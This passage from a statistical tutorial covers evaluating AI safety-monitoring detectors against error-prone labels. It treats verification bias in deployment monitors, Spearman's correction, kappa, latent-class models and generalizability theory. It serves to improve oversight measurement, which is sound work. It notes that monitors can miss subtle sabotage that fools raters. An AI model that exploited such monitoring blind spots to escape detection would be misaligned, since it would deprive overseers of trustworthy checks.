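A cheaper approach is to relabel only the positives. In the set of 1,000 transcripts with 10 unsafe ones, a second rater would read the 58 or so that the first rater flagged, and a transcript would stay labelled "unsafe" only if both raters agreed. The chance of wrongly labelling a safe transcript falls from 5% to 0.25%. About nine transcripts keep the "unsafe" label, and 72% of those labels are correct, up from 14%. A flawless detector's measured recall rises from 0.14 to 0.72, and the limit on phi rises from 0.32 to 0.68.

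However, the benchmark now misses more unsafe transcripts. Both raters have to flag an unsafe transcript for it to be labelled correctly, so the share labelled correctly drops from 80% to 64%, and nobody rechecks those the first rater passed. The gain also depends on the raters making independent errors. If some safe transcripts look alarming to everyone, the second rater will repeat the first rater's mistakes and the check will remove few of them.

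It is very important to choose which labels to recheck without using the detector's output. Benchmark builders are often tempted to recheck only the transcripts where the detector and the label disagree, since one of the two must be wrong. Suppose they do this with a detector that flags a random 5% of transcripts, and treat the second label as final. The second rater overturns most of the positive labels that the detector missed, because most were mistakes. The positive labels that the detector matched by chance are never rechecked, so the mistakes among them stay in the benchmark. The second rater also adds a few mistaken positives by wrongly agreeing with the detector where the first label was negative. The detector's measured recall rises from 5% to 39%, although its flags are still random.

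This problem is even worse for monitoring in deployment, because reviewers usually see only the transcripts that the detector flagged. This is known as verification bias. OpenAI's system works this way, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and the company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 of them unsafe. It catches 600 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1,980 safe ones. Reviewers who check only the 2,580 flagged transcripts, and make no errors, will find that 23% are unsafe, which is the detector's true precision. But they won't see the 400 unsafe transcripts it missed, so its recall will look like 100% instead of 60%.

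To estimate how many unsafe transcripts the detector missed, somebody has to read a random sample of the 97,420 it passed. In a sample of 1,000, perfect reviewers would expect to find about four unsafe transcripts, each representing about 97 in the full set. With so few cases, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 38% to 85%. If ordinary raters with the error rates in the table labelled everything once, they would wrongly flag 4,851 safe transcripts among those the detector passed. These would far outnumber the 400 real misses, and measured recall would come out near 10%. So the same detector could appear to catch all the unsafe transcripts or very few of them, depending on which transcripts people read.

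Cases found without the monitor are a fairer test of its recall than its own alerts. LLMBase reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves. But people tend to report what they can see, so a monitor could pass this test and still miss subtle misbehaviour.

### Verifying a very low false-alarm rate

A detector that reads millions of transcripts needs a false-positive rate far below 5%. Suppose a developer says the rate is 0.1%, or one safe transcript in 1,000, and a benchmark builder tries to confirm this with one label per transcript, from raters who wrongly flag 5% of safe transcripts.

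In 10,000 safe transcripts, the detector wrongly flags 10 and a rater wrongly flags 500. If detectors and raters tend to be misled by the same things, such as a harmless mention of a bomb, all 10 of the detector's false alarms could be among the rater's 500. The benchmark would then count them as correct detections and report a false-positive rate of zero. It would also report zero for a detector that wrongly flagged the same 500 transcripts as the rater. A reported rate of zero therefore shows only that the true rate is between 0 and 5%, unless the builder has a separate reason to think the errors are unrelated.

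Unrelated errors don't solve the problem, because the raters also miss real cases of misbehaviour. At a base rate of 1%, they mislabel 2 in every 1,000 transcripts as safe. A flawless detector flags these transcripts, so its measured false-positive rate is 0.21%. For a detector with a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.31%. To recover the 0.1%, the builder would have to know the raters' miss rate very accurately, since an error of a few percentage points in $s$ shifts the estimate by a large fraction of 0.1%.

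Better labels on a small number of transcripts will help more than extra single labels on all of them. Every false alarm is one of the detector's flags, so it is fine to check only the flags here, though not when measuring recall. With a few dozen flags, a builder can have five people read each one. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will wrongly confirm only about 0.1% of false alarms. The builder can also run the detector on transcripts known to be safe because of how they were made. If it raises no false alarms on 3,000 of these, the upper end of a 95% interval for the false alarm rate would be 0.1%, but only for safe transcripts of that kind.

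## Correcting a detector's score for label error

Random errors in the labels lower a detector's correlation with them by a factor of $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the labels' reliability. A benchmark builder with a good estimate of $R$ can divide the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ to estimate how closely the detector's scores follow the consensus scores. This corrected estimate is often much less certain than it looks.

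### Spearman's formula

Spearman's 1904 formula is for two measurements, $x$ and $y$, that both contain error. If they correlate at $r_{xy}$ and have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, the correlation between their true scores is

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}}$$

Psychometricians call this the correction for attenuation. It assumes that the errors in $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated with each other and with the true scores.

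A detector needs only half of it. If $r$ is the detector's correlation with the labels, then

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R}}$$

This is the earlier equation $\mathrm{corr}(f, L) = \mathrm{corr}(f, T) \times \sqrt{R}$, solved for the detector's correlation with the consensus score. The result is also the detector's score as a fraction of the highest score it could have reached.

A detector whose scores vary between runs has its own reliability. Dividing by the square root of that reliability as well would show how the average of endless runs would perform. But a monitor that reads each transcript once in deployment will miss some unsafe ones because of this variation, and its score should reflect that. A team that plans to average five runs can test the five-run average, though averaging may help less than the team hopes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges marked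 essays several times each, and averaging the repeated marks made them more stable but no more accurate.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also corrects only one side of its comparison. It compares how psychological scales correlate in people's answers and in language models' answers, and corrects only the human correlations because the models have no comparable reliability figure.

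$R$ has to be the reliability of the labels that the builder used. Suppose a detector correlates at 0.60 with the average of five raters, and a single label has a reliability of 0.40. The average of five has a reliability of 0.77, so the corrected correlation is $0.60/\sqrt{0.77} = 0.68$. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.40}$ instead would give 0.95 and make the detector look almost perfect.

A simulation by Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, shows how much the correction can matter. They generated true scores for 10,000 responses, then added random errors to create 200 raters and 25 automatic scorers. One scorer correlated at 0.91 with the true scores. Its correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 when the raters correlated with each other at 0.40, and 0.86 when they correlated at 0.80. By the Spearman–Brown formula, those averages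 have reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.89. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the corresponding reliability gives 0.91 in both cases.

The correction helps a builder compare detectors tested on different benchmarks. It can't change the ranking within one benchmark, because it divides every detector's correlation by the same number. Loukina and colleagues also tried a common shortcut, subtracting the agreement between human and machine from the agreement between two humans. When they tested different scorers against different raters, the shortcut ranked some nearly perfect scorers below mediocre ones.

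A corrected score is easy to misread. Uehara corrects the speech scorer's result from 0.82 to 0.83 and warns readers not to take 0.83 as the human standard, which is only about 0.60.

### Intervals and values above 1

Suppose a detector correlates at 0.50 with single labels whose reliability is 0.45. The corrected correlation is 0.50 divided by the square root of 0.45, or about 0.75. If the reliability was estimated from about 70 transcripts with two labels each, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.62. The corrected correlation would be 1.00 at a reliability of 0.25 and 0.64 at a reliability of 0.62, so the detector could be anywhere from flawless to fairly mediocre.

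That range leaves out the uncertainty in the 0.50. If the 0.50 comes from 200 other transcripts, its own interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60, and combining the two sources of error gives an interval of about 0.56 to 1.03 for the corrected correlation.

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but a corrected estimate can, because chance may push $r$ up or $R$ down. If the interval also covers values well below 1, chance alone could explain the result. If the whole interval lies above 1, one of the assumptions is probably false. The builder may have used the reliability of single labels for a benchmark that averages several, or estimated $R$ on transcripts that were unusually alike. The detector may also make the same mistakes as the raters, which raises $r$ without making the detector better.

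*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* caps corrected values at 1. Benchmark builders shouldn't do this, because a reader who sees 1.00 can't tell whether the calculation gave 1.00 or 1.40. The same study found that its corrections were too large for short subscales, whose reliabilities it had underestimated. Underestimating $R$ always makes the correction too large.

The bootstrap that Tang and colleagues used for kappa is also the easiest way to get an interval for the corrected score. For each resample of the transcripts, the builder recalculates $r$ and $R$ and divides $r$ by $\sqrt{R}$. Each transcript's detector score and all its labels have to stay together, because a resample with many clear-cut transcripts tends to raise both $r$ and $R$, so part of the error cancels when one is divided by the root of the other. If $r$ and $R$ come from separate samples, the builder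 should resample each one separately. The builder should keep values above 1 in the results. Some resamples may give an $R$ of zero or less, for which no correction exists, and the builder should report how often that happens. The interval treats the raters as fixed, so it will be too narrow if there were only three or four of them and the benchmark is meant to represent a larger pool.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) correlates the AUROC of AI judges with another noisy measure, and corrects for error in both to estimate how the underlying quantities are related. It estimates each reliability by splitting the data in half, which requires a Spearman–Brown adjustment. Without the adjustment, the corrected correlation for one task, peer review, exceeded 1 in 42% of the bootstrap resamples.

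Sometimes the labels are too unreliable to correct for. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with human workers in many occupations. The average human rating for an occupation had an estimated reliability of only 0.093, which gives a limit of about 0.30, so the correction would more than triple any score. The study's interval for the reliability gives a limit between 0.14 and 0.40. The study calls its limit "assumption-dependent context", partly because the 0.093 reflects both disagreement between raters and differences between the tasks they happened to rate. In such cases, a builder should publish the raw correlation and the reliability without the correction.

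### Correcting a kappa

Many benchmarks have yes/no labels and report kappa instead of a correlation. Kappa can replace the correlation if the detector and the raters flag the same share of transcripts, because it then equals phi, the correlation for yes/no labels. Cohen extended this result in 1968 to ordered scales, using kappa with squared weights.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, used this to build a version of Spearman's formula for categories. They start with two groups of raters, $X$ and $Y$, who label the same items. Cross-kappa, $\kappa_x$, measures how well raters in one group agree with raters in the other:

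$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here $d_o$ is how often a rater from $X$ and a rater from $Y$ disagree about the same item, and $d_e$ is how often they would disagree if someone paired their labels at random. Dividing by the agreement within each group gives normalized cross-kappa:

$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X}\,\sqrt{\kappa_Y}}$$

Wong and colleagues tested normalized cross-kappa on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They compared each pair of cities on 31 emotions, and across these comparisons the measure had a correlation of 0.99 with Spearman's corrected correlation. The two measures therefore rise and fall together, but they could still give different values.

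For "awe", raters in Mexico City and Budapest had a cross-kappa of just 0.08. But raters from the same city had a kappa of only about 0.12, so the normalized value is 0.69. The raters in the two cities had fairly similar ideas of awe, but they all found it hard to spot. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but cross-kappa between them was −0.03. Each group was fairly consistent, so the two groups evidently meant different things by the word, and no correction can fix that difference.

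To use the formula for a detector, the builder treats the detector as one of the groups and sets its reliability to 1. The corrected score is then the kappa between the detector and the raters divided by the square root of the kappa between raters. For comparisons with experts, Wong and colleagues also mention dividing by the experts' kappa instead of its square root. The result is 1 when the detector agrees with an expert as well as another expert would, and a flawless detector scores higher than 1. If the experts' kappa is 0.64, for example, a flawless detector can get 0.80/0.64, or 1.25. Both versions are useful, but readers need to know which one a benchmark reports.

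If the detector flags many more or fewer transcripts than the raters do, phi is a better starting point than kappa. In the calculator experiment, dividing the detector's kappa by the square root of the annotators' kappa gives 0.54, and dividing its phi by the same number gives 0.61. Neither figure means much, because the interval for the annotators' kappa includes zero.

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes a practical use of this correction. Google wanted to know whether new labelling tools helped general reviewers spot advertisements that broke its policies. Reviewers with the old tools agreed with each other more than the experts did, but they flagged too many advertisements. Reviewers with the new tools agreed with each other less. Agreement between an individual reviewer and an individual expert rose only slightly with the new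 tools, but the corrected figure showed that the reviewers' pooled verdicts had moved much closer to the experts'. Anyone who looked only at agreement within each group would have kept the old tools.

### The dispute over supervisors' ratings

Personnel psychologists disagree about this correction because it changes how useful hiring tests appear. They usually judge a test by its correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance, and two supervisors often rate the same employee differently. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, combined earlier studies and found a mean correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' overall ratings. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.52}$ raises every test's correlation by 39%, so 0.25 becomes 0.35.

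Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, objected that differences between raters are not all random error. One supervisor may be consistently harsh, or two supervisors may see different parts of an employee's work. They argued that the correlation between raters can be higher or lower than the true reliability, and recommended generalizability theory, which estimates each source of variation separately.

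Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones defended the practice in their reply, *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000). They argued that Murphy and DeShon had confused reliability with validity and had wrongly assumed that classical models can deal only with random slips. They also warned that the objection, if taken seriously, would rule out every measurement model in psychology. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that the field had moved past these ideas and that a measurement model should reflect how raters produce their ratings.

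The 0.52 is also in doubt. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found a reliability of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. Correcting with 0.65 raises the correlation of 0.25 to 0.31 instead of 0.35. The paper recommends using a reliability from the same kind of job rather than one overall average. Builders of oversight benchmarks should likewise estimate $R$ on the benchmark's own transcripts, because a figure from another benchmark could be off by more than the 0.13 between these two estimates.

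For detectors, much of the dispute depends on the target. If the target is the average view of a pool of raters, a rater's lasting quirks count as error, just as careless slips do, because both move the label away from that average. Agreement between raters drawn at random from the pool is then the right basis for $R$, as Schmidt and colleagues say. Raters who read the same transcript also see the same events, which removes one reason two supervisors might disagree.

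Murphy and DeShon's objection matters more if the label is meant to show something else, such as whether a transcript breaks a written policy. If half the raters apply their own standards instead of the policy, the corrected score will measure how well the detector matches a mixture of policy and private opinion, not how well it detects policy violations.

A correlation can overstate reliability. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, the two can still have a correlation of 1. When different raters label different transcripts, that one-point gap adds error to the benchmark's labels, but the correlation between the raters does not reflect it. The resulting reliability estimate $R$ is too high, and the correction is too small. An intraclass correlation that counts differences in level between raters as error avoids the problem.

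### Known rater error rates

A corrected correlation doesn't show how many unsafe transcripts a detector misses. To estimate that, the builder needs to know how often the raters are wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 transcripts, 500 are unsafe. As before, raters catch 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. The detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. It flags 640 transcripts, raters label 875 as unsafe, and about 370 appear in both groups. The detector's measured recall is therefore 370/875, or 42%, less than half its true recall of 90%.

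Let $N$ be the number of transcripts, $F$ the number that the detector flags, $L$ the number labelled unsafe, $B$ the number in both groups, and $c$ the raters' specificity. Then

$$\text{true recall} = \frac{B - (1-c)F}{L - (1-c)N}$$

In the example this is (370 − 32)/(875 − 500), or 90%. The formula works because each subtraction leaves a count of truly unsafe transcripts multiplied by $s + c - 1$, where $s$ is the raters' sensitivity, and that factor cancels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for AI judges checked by people who make errors. It requires that the judge's errors be unrelated to the people's errors among items with the same true label.

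The formula for corrected recall doesn't include raters' sensitivity, but it requires a very accurate estimate of their specificity. If the builder used 96% instead of 95%, the corrected recall would be about 72%. With 94%, it would be about 120%, which is impossible. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 transcripts known to be safe, and even then the corrected recall could fall anywhere between those two values. Choi and colleagues point out that labelling more of the benchmark doesn't reduce the uncertainty from estimating specificity.

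Spearman's correction needs less information, only the raters' agreement with each other, but it gives a single correlation without separate figures for misses and false alarms. In the same example, the detector's phi with the labels is 0.45 and the kappa between two raters is 0.33. Dividing 0.45 by $\sqrt{0.33}$ gives 0.78, the detector's phi with the facts.

Similar algebra lets a team estimate how often a model is right from the verdicts of an error-prone AI judge. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of right answers, a share $b$ of wrong ones and a share $q$ of all answers, the share of right answers is

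$$\theta = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

People still have to check some answers to estimate $a$ and $b$, so Choi and colleagues asked whether using a judge saves any human work. They had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, using the judge would have required fewer human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings, compared with checking a random sample of answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it would not have required fewer labels in any pairing.

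Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time, but using them would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

When nobody knows the raters' error rates, a latent-class model can estimate them from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It assumes that every transcript has a hidden true category, that each rater has fixed error rates, and that raters' errors are unrelated once the true category is known. The fitting procedure starts from the majority verdicts and estimates how often each rater is wrong. It then recalculates the probability that each transcript is unsafe, giving more weight to the better raters,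 and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A builder can include the detector as an extra rater to estimate its recall.

Estimating the model requires at least as many independent numbers from the data as there are unknowns. Three raters giving yes/no labels can produce eight combinations, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and the base rate. Two raters supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

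Hui and Walter addressed this problem in 1980 by using two tests on two populations with different base rates. This gives six observed numbers from which to estimate six unknowns, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations. The builder of an oversight benchmark could use red-team runs as one population and ordinary traffic as the other. But raters probably make fewer mistakes on the red-team runs, which are more blatant, and this would make the estimates wrong.

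The latent-class model also always has a second solution, in which "safe" and "unsafe" swap places and good raters appear worse than chance. Ruling it out requires assuming that raters are better than chance, meaning $s + c > 1$. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this assumption in a model of one AI judge that rates each item many times. The smallest judge it tested accepted 88% of right answers but also 79% of wrong ones, so a majority vote over repeated ratings would accept nearly everything. The latent-class model can still use the nine-point difference, but the gap is too small for it to sort the answers well.

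The weakest assumption is usually that errors are unrelated. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) shows that Dawid and Skene's model misses patterns in real ratings because it does not account for how hard each item is. If a subtle case of sabotage fools most raters, their agreement counts in the model as evidence that the transcript is safe. The paper adds a difficulty level for each item. Medical statisticians have also developed models for tests whose errors are related. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two of these, both of which need at least three tests.

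Label error is hard to correct when the judges are AI models, since the same transcript may mislead several of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) starts from Dawid and Skene's model to weight judges by their estimated reliability. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) is more cautious and allows the judges' errors to be related in any way. Their verdicts then give only a range for the true rate, and narrowing it requires outside evidence of the judges' accuracy. A builder who can include some planted cases should use them to check the estimates from Dawid and Skene's model before relying on it.

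### Strict and lenient raters

Part of the disagreement between raters comes from some being stricter than others, and this part is predictable enough to remove. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. For output $n$, criterion $i$ and rater $j$, the model is

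$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives score $k$ instead of the score just below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\rho_j$ the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ the rater's own threshold between the two scores. The thresholds allow for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

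For a single yes/no safety question, the model reduces to $\theta_n - \rho_j$, the log-odds that rater $j$ calls transcript $n$ unsafe. Here $\theta_n$ is how unsafe the transcript looks, and $\rho_j$ is how unsafe a transcript must look for the rater to call it unsafe half the time. If $\theta_n$ is 1, a rater with a $\rho_j$ of 0 will say "unsafe" 73% of the time, and a rater with a $\rho_j$ of 2 will say it 27% of the time.

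Raters have to label overlapping sets of transcripts. If one person labels only the first half of a benchmark and another only the second, the model can't distinguish a tolerant rater from a safer set of transcripts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item, with overlap between different raters across the dataset.

They applied the model to 6,312 sets of ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on four seven-point scales. By raw averages, the best AI system was T5, which ranked between the human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

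That is a big change, and there is reason to doubt it. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system, because they couldn't estimate a version that included all of them, so the scores may not be on the same scale. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

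AI judges differ in severity too. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart on average on a 1,000-point scale. Correcting the correlations for label error would not reveal this gap. Adjusting for severity did not convincingly change how the judges ranked, in contrast to the result for the summaries. But severity matters a lot when a fixed cutoff triggers an action, as with a monitor that pauses an agent above a certain suspicion score.

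Sunkavalli proposes having people mark 30 to 100 of the same essays, then shifting each judge's scale to match their marks. In the worst case, this cut the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. The shift has to be estimated again whenever the judge changes, because new versions of the same model moved scores by up to 133 points.

A builder who cares about the level of the scores, and not only their order, can use a different corrected statistic. Loukina and colleagues recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). With $S$ for the detector's score and $T$ for the consensus score on the same scale, it is

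$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of }(S - T)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

We cannot observe $T$, but the mean squared difference between the detector's outputs and the labels exceeds the mean squared difference between its outputs and $T$ by exactly the labels' error variance. The variance of the labels exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ by the same amount. Subtracting the error variance from both gives the two quantities needed to compute the PRMSE. Like the one-sided correction, this correction does not remove the detector's own errors.

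The worst scorers in the simulation correlated at 0.71 with the true scores, yet their PRMSE against those scores was about zero. Their errors were as large as the differences between responses, so giving every response the average score would have been just as accurate. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE to compare AI graders with a second human rater. That comparison is helpful because, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, there are no established thresholds for a good PRMSE.

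## Finding the sources of disagreement and choosing how many raters to use

The reliability figures so far put all disagreement between raters into one error term. A benchmark builder can use that term to calculate a limit on a detector's score, but not to decide what to change. If some raters are simply stricter than others, training or a statistical adjustment may help. If raters react differently to particular transcripts, the builder needs more raters. If the rubric is badly worded, adding raters who use the same rubric won't help.

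Generalizability theory, which Murphy and DeShon recommended in the dispute over supervisors' ratings, splits measurement error into its sources. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later standard text. A facet is any condition of measurement that can vary, such as the rater, the rubric or the day. A G study estimates how much variance each facet causes, and a D study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with five raters instead of two.

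### Transcripts crossed with raters

In the simplest G study, every rater labels every transcript, so transcripts are "crossed" with raters. The label that rater $j$ gives to transcript $i$ is

$$X_{ij} = \mu + t_i + r_j + u_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average label, $t_i$ is how far transcript $i$'s consensus score lies from that average, and $r_j$ is how much more or less often rater $j$ answers "unsafe" than the average rater. The remainder is $u_{ij}$. The old error term $E_{ij}$ is now $r_j + u_{ij}$.

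The residual $u_{ij}$ combines a rater's stable opinion of that transcript with one-off errors. Only repeat labels from the same rater can separate the two. The Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about AI systems that answer each test question only once.

To estimate the variances, the builder calculates three mean squares from $n_t$ transcripts and $n_r$ raters. The first, $MS_t$, is the variance of the transcripts' average labels multiplied by $n_r$. The second, $MS_r$, is the variance of the raters' average labels multiplied by $n_t$. The third measures what is left after removing both sets of averages:

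$$MS_u = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\left(X_{ij} - \bar{X}_{i\bullet} - \bar{X}_{\bullet j} + \bar{X}\right)^2}{(n_t-1)(n_r-1)}$$

where $\bar{X}_{i\bullet}$ is the average label for transcript $i$, $\bar{X}_{\bullet j}$ is the average label from rater $j$, and $\bar{X}$ is the average of all the labels. The expected value of $MS_u$ is $\sigma_u^2$. The other two contain that same noise plus the variance the builder wants, so

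$$\hat\sigma_t^2 = \frac{MS_t - MS_u}{n_r} \qquad \hat\sigma_r^2 = \frac{MS_r - MS_u}{n_t} \qquad \hat\sigma_u^2 = MS_u$$

Suppose three raters label 100 transcripts, about 14% of the labels are "unsafe", and the mean squares are 0.21 for transcripts, 1.06 for raters and 0.06 for the residual. The transcript variance is (0.21 − 0.06)/3, or 0.05. The rater variance is (1.06 − 0.06)/100, or 0.01, and the residual variance is 0.06. When a true variance is close to zero, the subtraction can give a negative estimate by chance, which researchers usually replace with zero.

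The rater variance is the least certain of these estimates because it comes from only three people. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.002 to about 0.4, which extends past 0.25, the largest variance a yes/no label can have. With 20 raters and the same mean squares, the interval would run from about 0.006 to 0.022. A builder who wants to know how much raters differ in strictness therefore needs many of them, even if each transcript in the finished benchmark gets only two or three labels.

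There are two reliability coefficients for the average of $k$ raters. The relative coefficient describes how well the averages rank transcripts:

$$\text{relative} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_u^2/k}$$

Strictness is missing from this formula because a strict rater who labels every transcript raises all the averages equally and leaves their order unchanged. The absolute coefficient describes how well the averages show each transcript's level:

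$$\text{absolute} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + (\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_u^2)/k}$$

| Raters per transcript | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

If a team reads the most suspicious transcripts first, it should use the relative coefficient, because it needs only a reliable ranking. The absolute coefficient is necessary when the team escalates every transcript that at least half its raters flag, because a stricter set of raters would lead to more escalations.

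In the limit on a detector's score, $R$ is the relative coefficient when the same raters label the whole benchmark and the absolute coefficient when different people label different transcripts. With one label per transcript, the limit in this example is 0.67 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

### When the rubric adds its own error

Suppose one rubric defines an unsafe run as "the agent acted without the user's permission" and another as "the agent exceeded its authority". Most runs would get the same label under both, but some wouldn't. For instance, if the user permits something that the agent's role forbids, the run would be unsafe only under the second rubric. These differences are transcript-by-rubric variance.

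If this variance is 0.02 and the benchmark uses a single rubric, the relative coefficient becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.02 + 0.06/k}$$

With three raters, the coefficient falls from 0.71 to 0.56. Adding raters shrinks only the last term, so even with unlimited raters the coefficient can't exceed 0.05/0.07, or 0.71, and the limit on a detector's correlation stays at 0.85. Averaging labels made under two rubrics would halve the 0.02 and raise the correlation limit for unlimited raters to 0.91.

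An agreement study with one rubric can't reveal the problem. The rubric affects every rater's score for a given transcript in the same way, so the 0.02 of variance it causes looks like a genuine difference between transcripts. The builder would estimate the transcript variance at 0.07 and report a coefficient of 0.78 for three raters, when the true figure is 0.56.

The 0.85 applies only to a detector that follows the average judgment across all reasonable rubrics. A detector prompted with the same rubric as the raters could score above 0.85 by reproducing the effects of the rubric's wording, but it might do worse against labels made under a different rubric.

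Whether this variance counts as error depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If a company wants to enforce one written policy, the policy's wording is part of what they should measure, so the 0.02 should be counted with the transcript variance. If the benchmark is meant to measure unsafe behaviour in general, the 0.02 is error, because the builder could have written many other rubrics for it.

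Researchers can measure how much disagreement comes from wording by having people or AI judges label the same transcripts under several wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that running one AI judge repeatedly with the same prompt won't work, because the wording never changes between runs. In the paper's simulations, three wordings and 210 responses were enough to recover the variance components on average.

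A builder should also check that the calculation doesn't find rubric effects where there are none. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) argues that a variance share can't be interpreted without knowing what the same estimator returns on data without the effect. For rubrics, the builder could randomly split labels made under one wording into two groups, treat the groups as if they came from different wordings, and rerun the analysis.

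### Ranking AI systems instead of transcripts

So far the transcript has been the object of measurement, meaning that the labels should capture differences between transcripts. That suits a benchmark for detectors. But developers often use the same labels to decide which AI system behaves more safely, which makes the system the object of measurement. Differences between transcripts from the same system, previously treated as signal, then become a source of error in the comparison.

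The two reliabilities can differ widely in essay marking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analysed two stories and two email replies from each of 30 students of Chinese, all marked by the same two trained people. For a single email task, the reliability of one person's mark was 0.85, so the markers largely agreed on who had written the better replies. But one person's mark on one email had a reliability of only 0.54 as a measure of how well a student writes emails in general.

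The variance components explain the gap. The variance between students was 0.504, and the variance from students doing better on one email task than the other was 0.297. The components for markers' differing views of students and their emails totaled only 0.142. With one email per student, even an unlimited number of markers would raise the coefficient only to 0.63, while two markers reading two emails per student would raise it to 0.72. If we treat AI systems as the students and their runs as the emails, careful labels on a handful of runs may still provide little evidence about which system is safer.

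A ranking can also be unreliable because the systems barely differ. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports coefficients for AI systems on several dimensions of behaviour. Only safety calibration fell below 0.80, at 0.60. The paper attributes this to most systems scoring near the top of the scale, not to disagreement between raters.

The largest study of this kind covers benchmarks scored by AI judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) tested 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). The systems answered open-ended chatbot requests from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, as well as requests from a fourth set chosen because systems differed a lot on it. Nine AI judges each scored the answers from 0 to 5 three times, producing about 350,000 judgments.

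With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and one run per judge, the relative coefficient for ranking systems is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j}}$$

On MT-Bench the components were roughly as follows. The system-by-judge and run-to-run figures are implied by Anand's coefficients.

| Component | Meaning | Variance | More of these reduce it |
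|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_s^2$ | Overall differences between systems | 0.044 | (this is the signal) |
| $\sigma_{si}^2$ | Systems doing better on some items | 0.286 | Items |
| $\sigma_{sj}^2$ | Judges favouring some systems | 0.029 | Judges |
| $\sigma_{sij}^2$ | Judges favouring some systems on some items | 0.267 | Items or judges |
| $\sigma_e^2$ | Changes between runs of a judge | 0.1 | Items, judges or runs |

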